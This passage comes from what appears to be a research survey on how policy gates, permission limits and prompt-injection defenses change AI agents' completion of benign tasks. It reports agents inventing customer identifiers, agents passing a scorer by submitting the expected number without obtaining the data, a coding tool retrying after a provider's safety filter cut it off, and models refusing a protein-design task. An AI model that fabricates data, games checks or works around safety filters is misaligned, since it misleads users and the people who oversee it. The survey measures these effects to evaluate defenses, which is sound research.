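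After more than 95% of rejections, the verifier accepted the actor's next proposal. The agents usually got past the verifier and then failed the task for some other reason. This acceptance rate is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the actor loops or stalls after nearly 85% of interventions, unless the loops extended over several turns.

In some of the successful runs, the agent declined the request. In one, a customer asked for a full refund on a basic-economy ticket and claimed to have booked it ten hours earlier. The verifier rejected the refund because the record showed an older booking. The agent explained the rule and transferred the customer to a human, which was the correct outcome. The false cancellation request in the experiment by Reddy and colleagues was similar.

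In most setups, fewer than 5% of runs were both successful and free of violations. The verifier did not cause this, because the rate was no better without it, at 0% for GPT-OSS-20B in both domains and 0.7% and 2.6% for GLM-4-9B. Most violations involved identifiers the agent had made up. When one customer declined to give personal details, the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the tool accepted it. The audit counts any identifier that doesn't come from data the tools returned. Read literally, this rule would include an order number the customer had just typed, so the audit may overstate the problem.

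The planner and the verifier use tokens at every turn, whether or not the verifier rejects anything, so the extra tokens don't measure how many tokens recovery takes either. A run with one check per action and no separate planner would use fewer tokens.

The results may also depend heavily on details of the setup. In a separate set of retail runs with the same 15-turn limit, GPT-OSS-20B completed 3.2% of tasks, compared with about 21% in the main experiment. The paper attributes the difference to randomness in the simulated customer, but the gap is larger than chance would normally produce. Dantas and colleagues searched six databases in late May 2026 and found that the claim rested on this one study. They rate the study at moderate risk of bias and call for an independent replication.

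### Blocks that the agent cannot clear

Sah and colleagues acknowledge that much larger models may recover differently. In *TACT-Bench*, Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested six other models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as customer-service agents for a simulated retailer. Their audit of benign runs shows which blocks the agents could overcome.

The study compared two gates. Tool-Guard is ordinary code that compares each proposed change with the database and earlier tool results. Policy-Guard uses a language model from the same model family as the agent to judge the change, based on the policy, the conversation and a checklist of requirements for each tool. When either gate blocks a change, it returns an error that explains the problem and suggests a permitted next step.

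Each of the six agents attempted 207 benign tasks, for 1,242 runs per gate. Tool-Guard blocked at least one call in 32 of these runs (2.6%) and Policy-Guard in 307 (24.7%). Hashemi Rad and colleagues compared every blocked call with the task's reference solution.

| Blocked calls in benign runs | Tool-Guard | Policy-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Not authorized for the task | 32 | 52 |
| Authorized, and passed later in the run | 0 | 175 |
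| Authorized, but never passed | 0 | 147 |

Policy-Guard held most of the 175 calls that passed later until the agent had completed a missing step, such as getting the customer's explicit confirmation. Some of these blocks were arguably correct. The audit compares only the call and its arguments with the reference solution, so it doesn't detect when an agent breaks the procedure by issuing the right refund before the customer has agreed to it.

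The other 147 authorized calls occurred in 101 runs, and 100 of those runs failed. In one failed run, the retailer's back office had already approved a refund that did not require the customer to return the item. The agent verified the customer's identity, found the approval, read back the details and got the customer's clear agreement. Policy-Guard detected the approval but blocked the refund three times because it found no proof of a completed claim review. Under the policy, the approval itself was that proof, so the agent had no other evidence to provide. It transferred the customer to a human and failed the task.

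Without a gate, 91 of the 1,242 benign runs failed. With Policy-Guard, 174 failed, so completion fell from 92.7% to 86.0%. Of those 174 failures, 100 had a permanently blocked call. That is more than the net increase of 83, so either some of those 100 runs would have failed anyway or Policy-Guard helped agents complete some other tasks.

These figures also imply that agents recovered in 43% to 67% of the benign runs that Policy-Guard blocked, since between 100 and 174 of those 307 runs failed. Of the blocked authorized calls, 54% eventually passed, while the rest occurred in runs that almost always failed. The compounding formula does not account for this difference because it gives every block the same chance of being overcome.

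A more capable agent doesn't necessarily recover more often. The six agents reached the correct outcome in 65% of the runs that Policy-Guard blocked, counting both benign and attacked runs, but Claude Opus 4.8 did so in only 41%. Opus probably makes fewer mistakes that a block can correct, so a larger share of its blocks are ones it can't recover from.

Reducing the number of blocks may remove mainly the harmless ones. Hashemi Rad and colleagues ran Opus with Policy-Guard without its checklist. It blocked something in 10 of the 207 benign runs, compared with 32 with the checklist, but all ten failed. The number of runs with a permanently blocked authorized call fell proportionally less, from 17 to 9.

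Tool-Guard's perfect record is partly due to how its developers prepared it. They wrote its rules by hand and, before the experiment, replayed the reference solutions to confirm that it blocked none of the authorized actions. Tool-Guard has no access to the conversation, so it misses violations that depend on what the customer said.

Many of the benign tasks differ only in names, orders and similar details, because the researchers wrote 23 tasks and made nine versions of each. If Policy-Guard permanently blocked every version of just two tasks for all six agents, 108 runs would fail, slightly more than the 100 observed. A retailer with a different mix of requests could therefore lose far more or far less work.

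### The same gates with a scripted agent

In the refund example, no reply from the agent could have satisfied the gate. In other cases, a permitted route exists but the agent doesn't find it. In *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the same gates with a language model and with a scripted agent. Comparing the two provides a way to tell these cases apart.

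The agents used simulated tools to change engineering designs, such as a plate that cools a battery. Each agent attempted 24 tasks three times with each gate. Eight tasks were normal, eight had ambiguous requirements, and eight had data that changed during the work. The weaker gate checked, for example, whether the agent was using the current version of a file. The stricter gate added engineering rules, such as that the plan must cover every required limit. If the agent hadn't finished after six turns, a human took over.

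The table shows the results for the language model, a Qwen model from Alibaba with 35 billion parameters. Each row covers 24 runs.

| Condition | Gate | Completed | Unsafe change made | Human took over | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Weaker | 24 | 0 | 0 | 15,282 |
| Normal | Stricter | 24 | 0 | 0 | 15,487 |
| Ambiguous | Weaker | 11 | 10 | 3 | 18,065 |
| Ambiguous | Stricter | 13 | 0 | 11 | 69,461 |
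| Drifting | Weaker | 17 | 6 | 1 | 23,559 |
| Drifting | Stricter | 17 | 0 | 7 | 44,553 |

The stricter gate eliminated all 16 unsafe changes, but completed tasks rose only from 52 to 54. Human takeovers rose from 4 to 18. In most runs where the gate prevented harm, the model apparently failed to find a safe way to finish.

The script did much better than the model. With the weaker gate, it completed 42 of 72 runs and made an unsafe change in the other 30. With the stricter gate, it completed 69, and a human took over the remaining three. Whoever wrote the script knew what the gate's refusals meant and could program a response to each, so these results don't estimate how a typical agent would perform. But a permitted route existed in at least 69 of the runs with the stricter gate. If the script and the model faced the same cases, at least 15 of the 18 human takeovers in the model's runs were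 avoidable.

Almost all the extra computation came from runs with difficult tasks. The stricter gate increased the model's token use by about 1% under normal conditions but nearly quadrupled it on ambiguous tasks. Across all conditions, tokens per completed task rose from about 1,100 to 2,400, excluding the work of the people who took over. Wang and colleagues did not measure that work or whether it led to a finished design.

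The same model recovered reliably in another experiment, in which the gate always put the first proposal on hold. In seven of the eight tasks, the agent could clear the hold by supplying evidence or repeating a check, and it did so within two turns in all 14 runs. The eighth task needed a human, and the agent correctly escalated to one in both runs. The experiment was small and the holds were scripted, but it suggests that the model could use a refusal when something specific was missing.

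Some blocks clear without any action by the agent. In a test of the gate alone, Wang and colleagues made each of four required records unavailable 20% of the time. The gate held 55.5% of acceptable changes, and every hold cleared once the records returned. By contrast, Policy-Guard permanently blocked an authorized call in only 8.1% of benign runs but lost nearly all of those runs, so an operator who compared only the two rates would choose the wrong gate.

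### Why a static false-block rate can mislead

A static false-block rate is measured on a fixed stream of proposed actions, so, like recordings of ungated runs, it doesn't show how an agent responds to a block. Ray contrasts this with a closed loop, in which a block can lead to a harmless retry, a better plan, a series of new violations or an abandoned task.

In the industrial experiment, the language model attempted 28 unsafe actions with the weaker gate and 64 with the stricter gate on the same tasks, probably because it kept trying after refusals instead of finishing with an unsafe change. A recording made with the weaker gate would therefore have given a poor estimate of how many actions the stricter gate would have to block.

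Ray's model also shows how the agent's likely reaction should affect the gate's decision. Let $v$ be the probability that the proposed action breaks the policy, $\lambda$ the cost of allowing a violation, and $w$ the cost of blocking an authorized action. Let $\Gamma$ be the difference between the expected cost of the rest of the run after a block and after the action goes through. The gate should block when

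$$\lambda v-w(1-v)\ge\Gamma.$$

Suppose a violation causes a loss of 10 and a false block causes a loss of 1. If a block has no effect on the rest of the run, $\Gamma=0$ and the gate should block any action with at least a 9% chance of being a violation. If a block typically sends the agent into a loop that adds a loss of 2, the threshold rises to 27%. The best threshold therefore depends on the agent, even if the policy and the actions are the same.

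A gate can also do better by using the run's history. Ray showed this with exact calculations for a small invented model with two steps and a possible retry. With the risk of an unsafe run limited to 5%, the best gate with a single fixed threshold had an expected cost of 1.137, compared with 0.551 for a gate that used the full history. These numbers don't estimate the improvement for any real agent.

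Ray's paired reruns on AgentDojo give some evidence of feedback in practice. Besides the strict gate described earlier, Ray tested a more lenient one that flagged 12% of calls. In the 389 paired cases, 29 attacks succeeded only without the lenient gate, and 22 succeeded only with it. The outcome changed in 51 cases, but the number of successful attacks fell by only seven. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changes the agent's behavior. Some of the changes could also be ordinary variation between runs, and more repetitions without a gate would show how much.

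In a larger set of 949 attacked runs, the agent completed 25.4% of the users' tasks without a gate and 24.3% with the lenient gate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ray recommends that anyone who evaluates a gate should report whether the agent can see the block and include paired reruns of this kind.

### When interrupting an agent lowers completion

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) studied interruptions triggered by predicted failure rather than by a policy. They trained a small model, called a critic, to predict during a run whether the agent would fail. If the critic predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning.

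The effect depends on two groups of tasks. Let $p$ be the share of tasks that the agent fails without interruptions. Interruptions rescue a share $r$ of these tasks and disrupt a share $d$ of the tasks that would have succeeded. Then

$$\text{change in completion}=pr-(1-p)d,$$

which is positive only when

$$p>\frac{d}{r+d}.$$

This is the completion loss from the first section with the sign reversed, since $pr$ is the share of tasks gained and $(1-p)d$ is the share lost. The rescue rate $r$ differs from the recovery rate used so far, which counts all blocked runs that succeed, including those that would have succeeded without a block.

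Given one failing and one successful example, the critic assigned the failing one a higher risk about 94% of the time. Yet no agent improved on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several sources. At best, completion stayed at 70.3% for GLM-4.7, fell from 57.0% to 54.7% for Qwen-3-8B, and fell from 64.0% to 38.5% for MiniMax-M2.1. The interruptions turned far more of MiniMax-M2.1's successful runs into failures than the reverse.

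Interruptions helped slightly on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks that the agents nearly always failed. Qwen-3-8B completed 5.8% of these tasks without interruptions and 8.6% when interrupted with warnings. Vasudev and colleagues had predicted an improvement from a pilot of 50 tasks, in which the agent failed 89% of the time. Interruptions turned about 12% of the pilot's failures into successes and disrupted about 56% of its successes. At those rates, interruptions help only if the agent fails more than 82% of tasks, as it did in the pilot. But at a success rate of 11%, the agent would complete only about five of the 50 tasks in a given round, so the estimate of the disruption rate $d$ is based on very few tasks.

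A policy gate intervenes when an action is forbidden, whether or not the run is likely to fail, so these values of $r$ and $d$ don't apply to it. The same accounting still applies, and it helps explain why gates raised completion in some experiments and lowered it in others. GPT-4o mini failed about 70% of airline runs in the experiment by Reddy and colleagues, so a gate would raise its completion rate if $r$ was more than 0.42 times $d$. The agents in *TACT-Bench* failed only 7.3% of benign runs without a gate, so $r$ would have to be nearly 13 times $d$ for a gate to raise their completion rate.

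A gate that raises completion for a weak agent can therefore lower it after the agent is upgraded, even if the gate disrupts the same share of successful runs, because the stronger agent has fewer failures to prevent and more successes to disrupt. The gate may still be worth having for the violations it stops, but its operator can't count on a completion gain measured before the upgrade.

### Testing four responses from the same point

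None of these experiments compares all four enforcement responses. Each study has its own gate, policy, tasks and agents, so the gap between FORGE's 76.5% recovery rate and the 21% in *The Verifier Tax* can't be attributed to any one of these differences. An experiment that isolates the effect of the response would keep the gate, policy, tasks and random seeds the same and change only what happens after the gate flags an action.

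In the cleanest version, the experimenter would run each task once up to the policy's first objection, save the conversation and the state of the tools, and then continue from that point with each of the four responses.

| Response | What the experimenter must fix in advance |
|---|---|
| Halt | Whether the task restarts, and how often |
| Error return | The wording of the refusal and the limit on further attempts |
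| Substitution | The replacement for each rule and what the agent learns about it |
| Escalation | How accurately and how quickly a scripted human decides |

A fifth continuation should let the action through and switch the gate off for the rest of the run. This would show how often the blocked runs would have succeeded without the gate, a comparison that *The Verifier Tax* lacks. Xu and Wu used a similar method when they replayed failed tool calls.

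The agent should continue several times from each saved point, because a single continuation might succeed or fail by chance. Reviewers should label each block as correct or false before they see the outcomes. They should also check whether the user got what she needed, since an automatic scorer might reject a successful substitution. For every continuation, the experimenter would record whether the agent completed the task, any later blocks, and the tokens and minutes of human attention used.

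Because every response starts from the same point, the exposure $E$ and the completion rate of unblocked runs are identical. Two responses with recovery rates $R_1$ and $R_2$ then differ in benign utility by exactly

$$E(R_1-R_2).$$

If a policy blocks actions in 10% of benign tasks, even a 50-point difference in recovery rates changes the total completion rate by only five points. Random variation would obscure much of an effect that small, so it is better to compare the recovery rates directly.

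The main practical difficulty is collecting enough blocked runs. By the standard calculation for independent groups, an experiment needs about 390 for each response to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 50% recovery rate from a 60% one. All four responses can be tested from the same 390 saved points. Collecting them takes about 3,900 benign runs if the policy blocks 10% of runs, and 15,000 at Tool-Guard's rate of 2.6%. The blocked runs also have to come from many different tasks, because nine copies of one refund request with different names will tend to hit the same rule and fail for the same reason.

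## Which benign tasks run into the policy

A benchmark's completion loss is an average over its tasks, and a policy usually affects those tasks unevenly. If group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the tasks and its completion rate falls by $d_g$ percentage points under the policy, then

$$\text{completion loss}=\sum_g w_g\,d_g.$$

The agent, gate and policy determine $d_g$, but whoever selects the tasks determines $w_g$. A few tasks can therefore decide the result, as may have happened in *TACT-Bench*.

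### Coding agents with restricted permissions

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured this unevenness for coding agents in *Permission Denied*. Their benchmark, Boundary-Bench, runs the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 under three levels of permission. In these tasks, an agent works at a command line to do things like compile a program, repair a code repository or train a small model.

| Level | Administrator rights | Network | Where the agent can write |
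|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Yes | Unrestricted | Anywhere |
| Non-root | No | Unrestricted | Wherever an ordinary user can |
| Strictest | No | 205 approved domains | The workspace and a few temporary and settings folders |

The operating system enforces these limits, and nobody tells the agent that a policy exists. A forbidden operation returns an ordinary system error, such as "403" from a blocked website or a message that a folder is read-only. The error includes no reason and no suggested alternative.

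Twelve agents, each a recent model paired with the software that runs it, attempted every task three times at each level. On average, they completed about 74% of the tasks at the open level and 59% at the strictest.

Part of that loss is unavoidable, because a strict policy can make a task impossible. To check whether each task still had a solution, Davidovich and colleagues first ran the benchmark's reference solution, a script known to solve the task, under the strictest policy. It still worked for 50 tasks. It failed for another 32, but for each of these the researchers wrote a different solution that obeyed the policy. For instance, one reference script downloads a statistics package from a blocked website, but the same source code is available on GitHub, which the policy allows.

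The other seven tasks have no permitted solution. Six require the agent to write to read-only system locations, and the seventh requires a file available only from a blocked website. At least 13 runs still passed the seventh task because the agent submitted the expected number, which was all the scorer checked. In the one run that the researchers describe in detail, the agent never obtained the data.

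The researchers also found five scoring programs that rejected valid work. One task asks the agent to build the database program SQLite and make it available as a command. Agents built it in their workspace, but the scorer checked only the location where an administrator would install it. The researchers changed the five scorers to accept the workspace as well and left every other check unchanged. At the strictest level, the success rate rose from 0% to 80.6% on the SQLite task and from 0% to 19.4% on another task. The success rates on the other three tasks did not change.

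The table shows the results by group. The open-level figure for the impossible tasks is calculated from the published averages, and the last column covers only runs with complete logs.

| Tasks | Number | Completed at the open level | Completed at the strictest level | Runs with a blocked operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution still works | 50 | 73.8% | 71.8% | 14.4% |
| Reference solution fails, another works | 32 | 70.3% | 54.5% | 51.6% |
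| No permitted solution | 7 | about 88% | 0% legitimately | 67.8% |

Agents found the first two groups about equally hard when nothing was restricted, so difficulty doesn't explain why one group lost 15.8 points and the other lost 2. The 2-point loss could be noise. Costs followed the same pattern. An average run cost 2.59 times as much as at the open level when the reference solution failed, and 1.14 times as much when it worked.

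An operator can use this result without running an agent. She can take scripts that already solve her organization's common tasks, run them under the proposed policy and see which fail. This won't predict every outcome, because an agent may take a different route from the script, but the 32 tasks identified this way accounted for 83.5% of the added failures among the 82 solvable tasks.

None of these failures involved a false block under the policy as written, because the operating system applied its rules correctly.

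### How the restricted runs failed

Agents rarely gave up when they met a restriction. The table covers the 82 solvable tasks and uses the repaired scorers. A run counts as out of time if it used at least 95% of the task's time limit, and as stopped early if it was among the shortest tenth of the runs on that task.

| Outcome | Open | Non-root | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
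| Out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Removing administrator rights alone caused three-quarters of the loss. At the strictest level, about 59% of the added failures were timeouts and 37% were wrong solutions. The timeouts are the opposite of the problem in *AgentGuard*, where agents often gave up too early after a block.

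The agents spent the extra time building workarounds. Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, on two tasks, 100 times per task at each of the open and strictest levels, and read all 200 restricted runs. On the first task, compiling a C compiler, the success rate stayed at about 84% at the strictest level, but the median cost rose to 2.9 times what it was at the open level. The cost rose by about the same factor on the second task, training an image classifier, and success fell from 90% to 29%. Failed runs cost roughly as much as successful ones, usually because the agent had abandoned the blocked route and was building its tools from source code or looking for substitute data.

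Some of the timeouts might disappear with longer time limits, since the benchmark's limits were set for agents with full permissions. A deployed agent without a deadline could complete more tasks than it would in the benchmark, but it would cost more to run.

The wrong solutions include work that was nearly finished. In one task, the agent has to install a statistics package and use it to fit a model. Agents found the package through an approved source and calculated the right answers in 34 of 36 runs. But each agent had installed it where only its own script could find it. The scorer could not load the package in a new session, so it rejected all 36 runs. At the open level, 89% of runs had passed.

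Agents also repeated some blocked operations far more than others. Runs with at least one network block had 10.5 on average, and one run had 171. By a rough count, 62% of the network blocks came from retrying a site that the policy had already blocked in the same run. Agents never repeated an operation after a read-only error. They may have retried blocked sites because a "403" from a website can look like a temporary problem, but some of the repeats came from installation programs that retry automatically.

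In logged runs with at least one blocked operation, agents still completed 59.1% of the tasks whose reference solution worked and 46.7% of the tasks that needed another solution. Multiplying these rates by the exposures in the earlier table, we roughly estimate that halting at the first blocked operation could have lowered the completion rate by up to 8.5 percentage points in the first group and 24 in the second.

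The experiment also included an unplanned comparison between stopping and retrying. The model providers' safety filters flagged 98 runs, mostly for suspected cybersecurity risks. When OpenAI's filter cut off a response, OpenAI's coding tool Codex reconnected and tried again. Of the 43 affected runs, 25 continued and 23 of those passed. Anthropic's filters flagged the other 55 runs, all of which ended there. The models and tasks differed, so this doesn't isolate the effect of retrying. All 98 runs came from 16 of the 89 tasks. Every Claude model in the experiment refused one protein-design task, so a biologist could run into these refusals often while most other users never see one.

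### The same policy with other work

Suppose a company's tasks are all solvable and a share $a$ of them need a new approach under the strictest policy. If each group loses as much as it did in Boundary-Bench, the company's completion loss is

$$15.8\,a+2.0\,(1-a)\ \text{percentage points}.$$

The next table also includes impossible tasks, which lose about 88 points. The first and last rows are invented mixes.

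| Reference solution works | Another solution needed | No permitted solution | Completion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0% | 3.4 points |
| 61% (the 82 solvable tasks) | 39% | 0% | 7.4 points |
| 56% (all 89 tasks) | 36% | 8% | 13.7 points |
| 30% | 50% | 20% | 26 points |

The loss in the first row might apply to a team that edits code in its own project, and the loss in the last row to a team that maintains servers. The agents, policy and enforcement are the same in every row, yet the loss varies by a factor of nearly eight. The seven impossible tasks are only 8% of the tasks in the full benchmark but contribute about half of its loss.

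These are rough estimates. The two-point loss in the first group may really be zero, which would bring the top row down to 1.6 points. A company's own tasks could be harder to reroute than the benchmark's. But a company would probably approve the sites its staff use every day, whereas the researchers deliberately didn't add websites to the approved list to suit the tasks.

With GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex, the policy also raised the cost per completed task more than the total cost. One pass through all 89 tasks cost $13.28 at the open level and $15.41 at the strictest, an increase of 16%. But Luna completed 71.9% of the tasks at the open level and 53.9% at the strictest, so the cost per completed task rose 55%, from about 21 to 32 cents.

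| Agent | Completed, open | Completed, strictest | Increase in cost per run | Cost per completed task | Increase in cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 53.9% | 16% | $0.21 to $0.32 | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 55.1% | 21% | $1.74 to $2.82 | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 74.2% | 29% | $0.61 to $0.89 | 46% |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 74.9% | 167% | $0.63 to $1.85 | 193% |

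Luna's cost per run rose the least of all 12 agents, but its cost per completed task rose more than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model. Grok 4.5 lost the fewest tasks and had by far the largest increase in cost. Much of that increase came from the seven impossible tasks. One pass through them cost Grok about $1.28 at the open level and $48 at the strictest, which was 39% of its total bill. Halting the runs would have avoided most of this waste, but it would also have ended runs that later succeeded.

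### A policy written for each task

A fixed policy is too strict for some tasks and too loose for others. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this by having a language model write a new policy for every request. The model receives only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so an attacker's text can't reach the model in ordinary tasks.

A Sapien policy describes permitted sequences of tool calls. If the user asks the agent to refund whoever sent her money last week, the policy can require the agent to list her transactions first. The policy then allows a payment only if the recipient appears in that list as a sender and the amount appears there too. The agent receives a copy of the policy before it starts and, with each refusal, learns which check failed.

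On AgentDojo's 97 benign tasks, the agent completed one to five fewer tasks with Sapien than without a policy, depending on the model. The models tested were Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. With a simpler gate, which only lists the permitted tools for each task, the agent completed zero to two fewer tasks than without a policy.

Many of Sapien's losses were due to wrong guesses about data the policy writer hadn't seen. In one task, the user asked about the "London Luxury Hotel", but the booking system lists it as "London Luxury", so a check for the exact name failed. In another, the user asked the agent to update the standing order for her rent, but the bank's records list it as a one-time payment, so the gate blocked the update. The policy writer also sometimes left out a tool that the agent needed to look something up. These are clear false blocks, since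 the user had asked for the action.

Refusals were rare on AgentDojo but often made the task fail. The gate refused 54 actions in 388 runs, or 0.14 per run, and 11 of the 20 runs with a refusal failed. Most of the refused actions were the ones that would have finished the task, such as changing a payment or sending an email, and the agent had no other way to finish. It either repeated the call or gave up.

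Agents met many more refusals on Toolathlon, a set of 108 longer tasks across 32 applications, but got past most of them. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the gate refused 2.16 actions per task, about 15 times as many as on AgentDojo, and the agent resolved 84% of the refusals within one retry. Its completion rate stayed within four percentage points of the rate without a policy. The simpler list of permitted tools produced only 0.75 refusals per task but lost more tasks than Sapien. Whether a refusal led to a lost task depended on whether the agent had another way to complete it.

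Writing the policies added 43 to 100 seconds to each task on AgentDojo, about two-thirds of the running time. On Toolathlon it took 148 seconds, about a fifth of the total, and the agent needed fewer steps on many tasks because the policy also served as a plan.

### What five lost tasks can prove

Tiffany and colleagues describe Sapien's completion rates as on par with those of an agent without a policy. The differences are small, but 97 tasks are too few to tell whether they are due to chance.

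A sign test makes this precise. It ignores tasks that had the same result with and without the gate and looks only at those that changed. If the gate has no effect, each of these tasks is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like the toss of a coin. The probability that five changed tasks all go the same way is

$$2\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^5=\tfrac1{16}\approx0.06.$$

This probability is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so even Sapien's largest loss could be chance. The paper reports only the net difference, so the calculation assumes the case most favorable to finding an effect, in which the agent lost five tasks and gained none. If it lost seven and gained two, the net loss would still be five, but the probability would be 0.18.

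A benchmark result with no gains needs at least six losses to reach the threshold. Suppose a gate ruins 5% of an agent's tasks and never helps. A test with 97 tasks would produce six or more losses only 36% of the time, so it would usually miss the effect. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 160 tasks, and more if the agent's results vary from run to run.

Adding tasks makes the test more sensitive only if some of them come near the policy's limits. A thousand tasks that never trigger the gate would add no losses or gains and would only lower the average loss.

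### Tasks that the agent can't plan in advance

Security measures often break tasks in which the agent has to revise its plan after reading something, but AgentDojo has few of these. In most of its tasks, the agent can work out every step from the user's request. For example, to pay a bill stored in a file, it reads the file and sends the money. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks that require the agent to revise its plan. A defense that broke all six would lower AgentDojo's completion rate by only 6.2 points.

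The AgentDyn benchmark has 60 tasks that involve shopping, managing code on GitHub and everyday errands. A task takes 7.1 steps on average, twice as many as in AgentDojo. Each AgentDyn task includes at least one helpful instruction from an outside source. For example, a checkout page may tell the agent to log in first, and the agent may then need to fetch a one-time password from the user's email. Defenses that ignore every instruction in outside data do well on AgentDojo, where such instructions are rarely helpful, but they would leave the agent stuck at the checkout.

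The table shows how many tasks agents completed without any attack.

| Defense | How it restricts the agent | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| ProtectAI detector | Looks for injected instructions in tool outputs | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| Tool filter | Fixes the available tools at the start | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | Turns the request into a fixed program | 0.0% | 0.0% |
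| Progent | Sets permissions for each tool and updates them during the run | 6.7% | 25.0% |
| DRIFT | Plans first, then checks departures from the plan | 30.0% | 36.7% |

Only some of these defenses are gates, but their results show that a restriction can look harmless on one set of tasks and cause large losses on another. Li and colleagues report that the tool filter and Progent preserve most of the agent's work on AgentDojo. On AgentDyn, the filter withholds tools that seem unnecessary at first but become essential later. Progent has to manage more tools, and its errors accumulate until it blocks almost everything the agent needs. CaMeL can't change its program after reading new information, so the agent completes nothing.

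These losses are much too large to be chance. GPT-4o completed 32 of the 60 tasks without a defense and five with the tool filter. It completed slightly more tasks with some other defenses than with none, but differences of a few tasks could be chance. Li and colleagues say that the defenses also perform poorly with newer models, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

AgentDyn is an extreme case because every task in it requires the agent to revise its plan. GPT-4o lost 45 points on these tasks with the tool filter. If it lost nothing on tasks the agent can plan in advance, the overall loss would be 2.8 points with AgentDojo's mix of tasks and 22.5 points if half of the tasks needed a revised plan.

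The experiment also excludes help from the user. Agents often stopped to ask for confirmation before a step such as fetching a password from an email, which counted as a failure, so Li and colleagues told them to complete every task without asking. In practice, a user could approve the step, so a defense that escalates to the user might lose far fewer tasks while prompting the user more often.

Sapien can handle tasks like these without a prompt. If the user asks the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list, the policy at first lets the agent only read the list. The policy writer then adds rules for the tasks on it. In one AgentDojo task, the simpler gate blocked all email because the user hadn't mentioned any, so the task failed when the list required a reply. Sapien allowed an email only to the sender of the list. The extra rules take between 74 and 196 seconds to write, and anyone who can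 edit the list can influence them. Tiffany and colleagues didn't test Sapien on AgentDyn, so it isn't known how well this works when every task needs it.

### Data that changes before the agent acts

An agent can also run into a policy because of what other people do. Suppose an agent reads that a data file has passed its checks, and a colleague adds a note to the file's record while the agent is deciding to publish it. The file is still fit to publish, but a gate that requires the record to be unchanged will block the agent. The block would have been right if the colleague had instead marked the file as faulty.

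*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* compares three ways to handle such changes. The strictest gate blocks an action if anything has changed since the agent last looked. A version check blocks it only if the relevant record has changed. A condition check reads the current record and blocks the action only if a fact that makes the action safe no longer holds.

The researchers tested all three on a real database with 16 kinds of operation, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting someone access. They paired harmful changes with harmless ones and made each change just before the agent's action took effect.

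| Gate | Harmless changes that led to a block | Harmful changes missed in the main test | Unforeseen hazards missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything changed | 100% | 0 | 2 of 5 |
| Record changed | 80% | 0 | 2 of 5 |
| Safety condition broken | 0% | 0 | 5 of 5 |

In the main test, the condition check stopped every harmful action and blocked no benign ones. But the test used the same list of conditions that the check's designers had written in advance. When the researchers added five hazards that weren't on the list, such as an expired approval, the condition check missed all five. The cruder gates caught three of them because the record had changed.

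The 80% figure for the version check depends on the share of harmless changes that the researchers chose. In a second experiment, they varied that share while 16 other programs kept changing the records at random moments. The version check wrongly blocked 4.8% of the agents' attempts when 10% of the changes were harmless, and 45.5% when 70% were. At 70%, agents safely completed 33.5% of their attempts with the version check and 77.8% with the condition check.

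The version check and the agents' work were the same in both cases. An operator could therefore see the false-block rate rise almost tenfold because her colleagues started adding more notes to their files. A test on a copy of the database with little activity would not have shown this increase.

### Ambiguous requests

Claude Code's auto mode also blocks benign actions at different rates in different kinds of traffic. Anthropic's figure of 0.4% comes from its employees' ordinary use. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), a stress test of the same product, used tasks designed to leave unclear how much the user had authorized. Auto mode blocked 22 of 111 benign actions, or 19.8%, about 50 times Anthropic's rate. With so few actions, the true rate for tasks like these could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 28%.

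Both figures can be right. If auto mode blocked 19.8% of ambiguous actions and no others, the overall rate would be 0.4% when ambiguous actions made up 2% of ordinary use. For a user whose agent took ambiguous actions a fifth of the time, the rate would be about 4%. If blocks were independent, more than half of that user's runs with 20 checked actions would include at least one false block.

Users can lower this share by naming the exact action they want. The stress test is therefore a poor guide to how often a careful user will be interrupted, as is Anthropic's average for a user who gives short, open-ended instructions.

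It's often impossible to tell from an action alone whether it is authorized. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), a benchmark for guardrails, therefore presents each of its 50 scenarios in four authorization contexts. A gate that treats every deletion the same way will either block the ones the user requested or allow the ones she didn't. Keeping the operation the same also prevents a gate from scoring well just because the benchmark's benign tasks look harmless.

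## Completion while an attack is under way

A gate that stops attackers should also let the user's own work continue during an attack. A low attack success rate can be misleading because an agent that does nothing never carries out an attacker's instructions, so papers also report utility under attack. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested DRIFT, a defense that checks an agent's actions against its plan, on 15 mostly small open models. No attack succeeded with four of the models, but those four completed fewer than 10% of the attacked tasks. Utility under attack also shows how easily an attacker can stop an agent from working, even if the attack achieves nothing else. Debenedetti and colleagues found that attacks lowered completion by 10 to 25 percentage points for most agents with no defense.

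The metric mixes several kinds of failure. The agent might have failed the task anyway, or the injected text might have distracted it. The gate might correctly block the attacker's action but end the user's task in the process, or it might wrongly block an action the user's task needs. The table shows 100 attacked runs for each of two imaginary gates.

| Outcome of the attacked run | Gate A | Gate B |
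|---|---|---|
| User's task completed | 50 | 50 |
| Agent would have failed anyway | 20 | 20 |
| Injected text derailed the agent | 15 | 2 |
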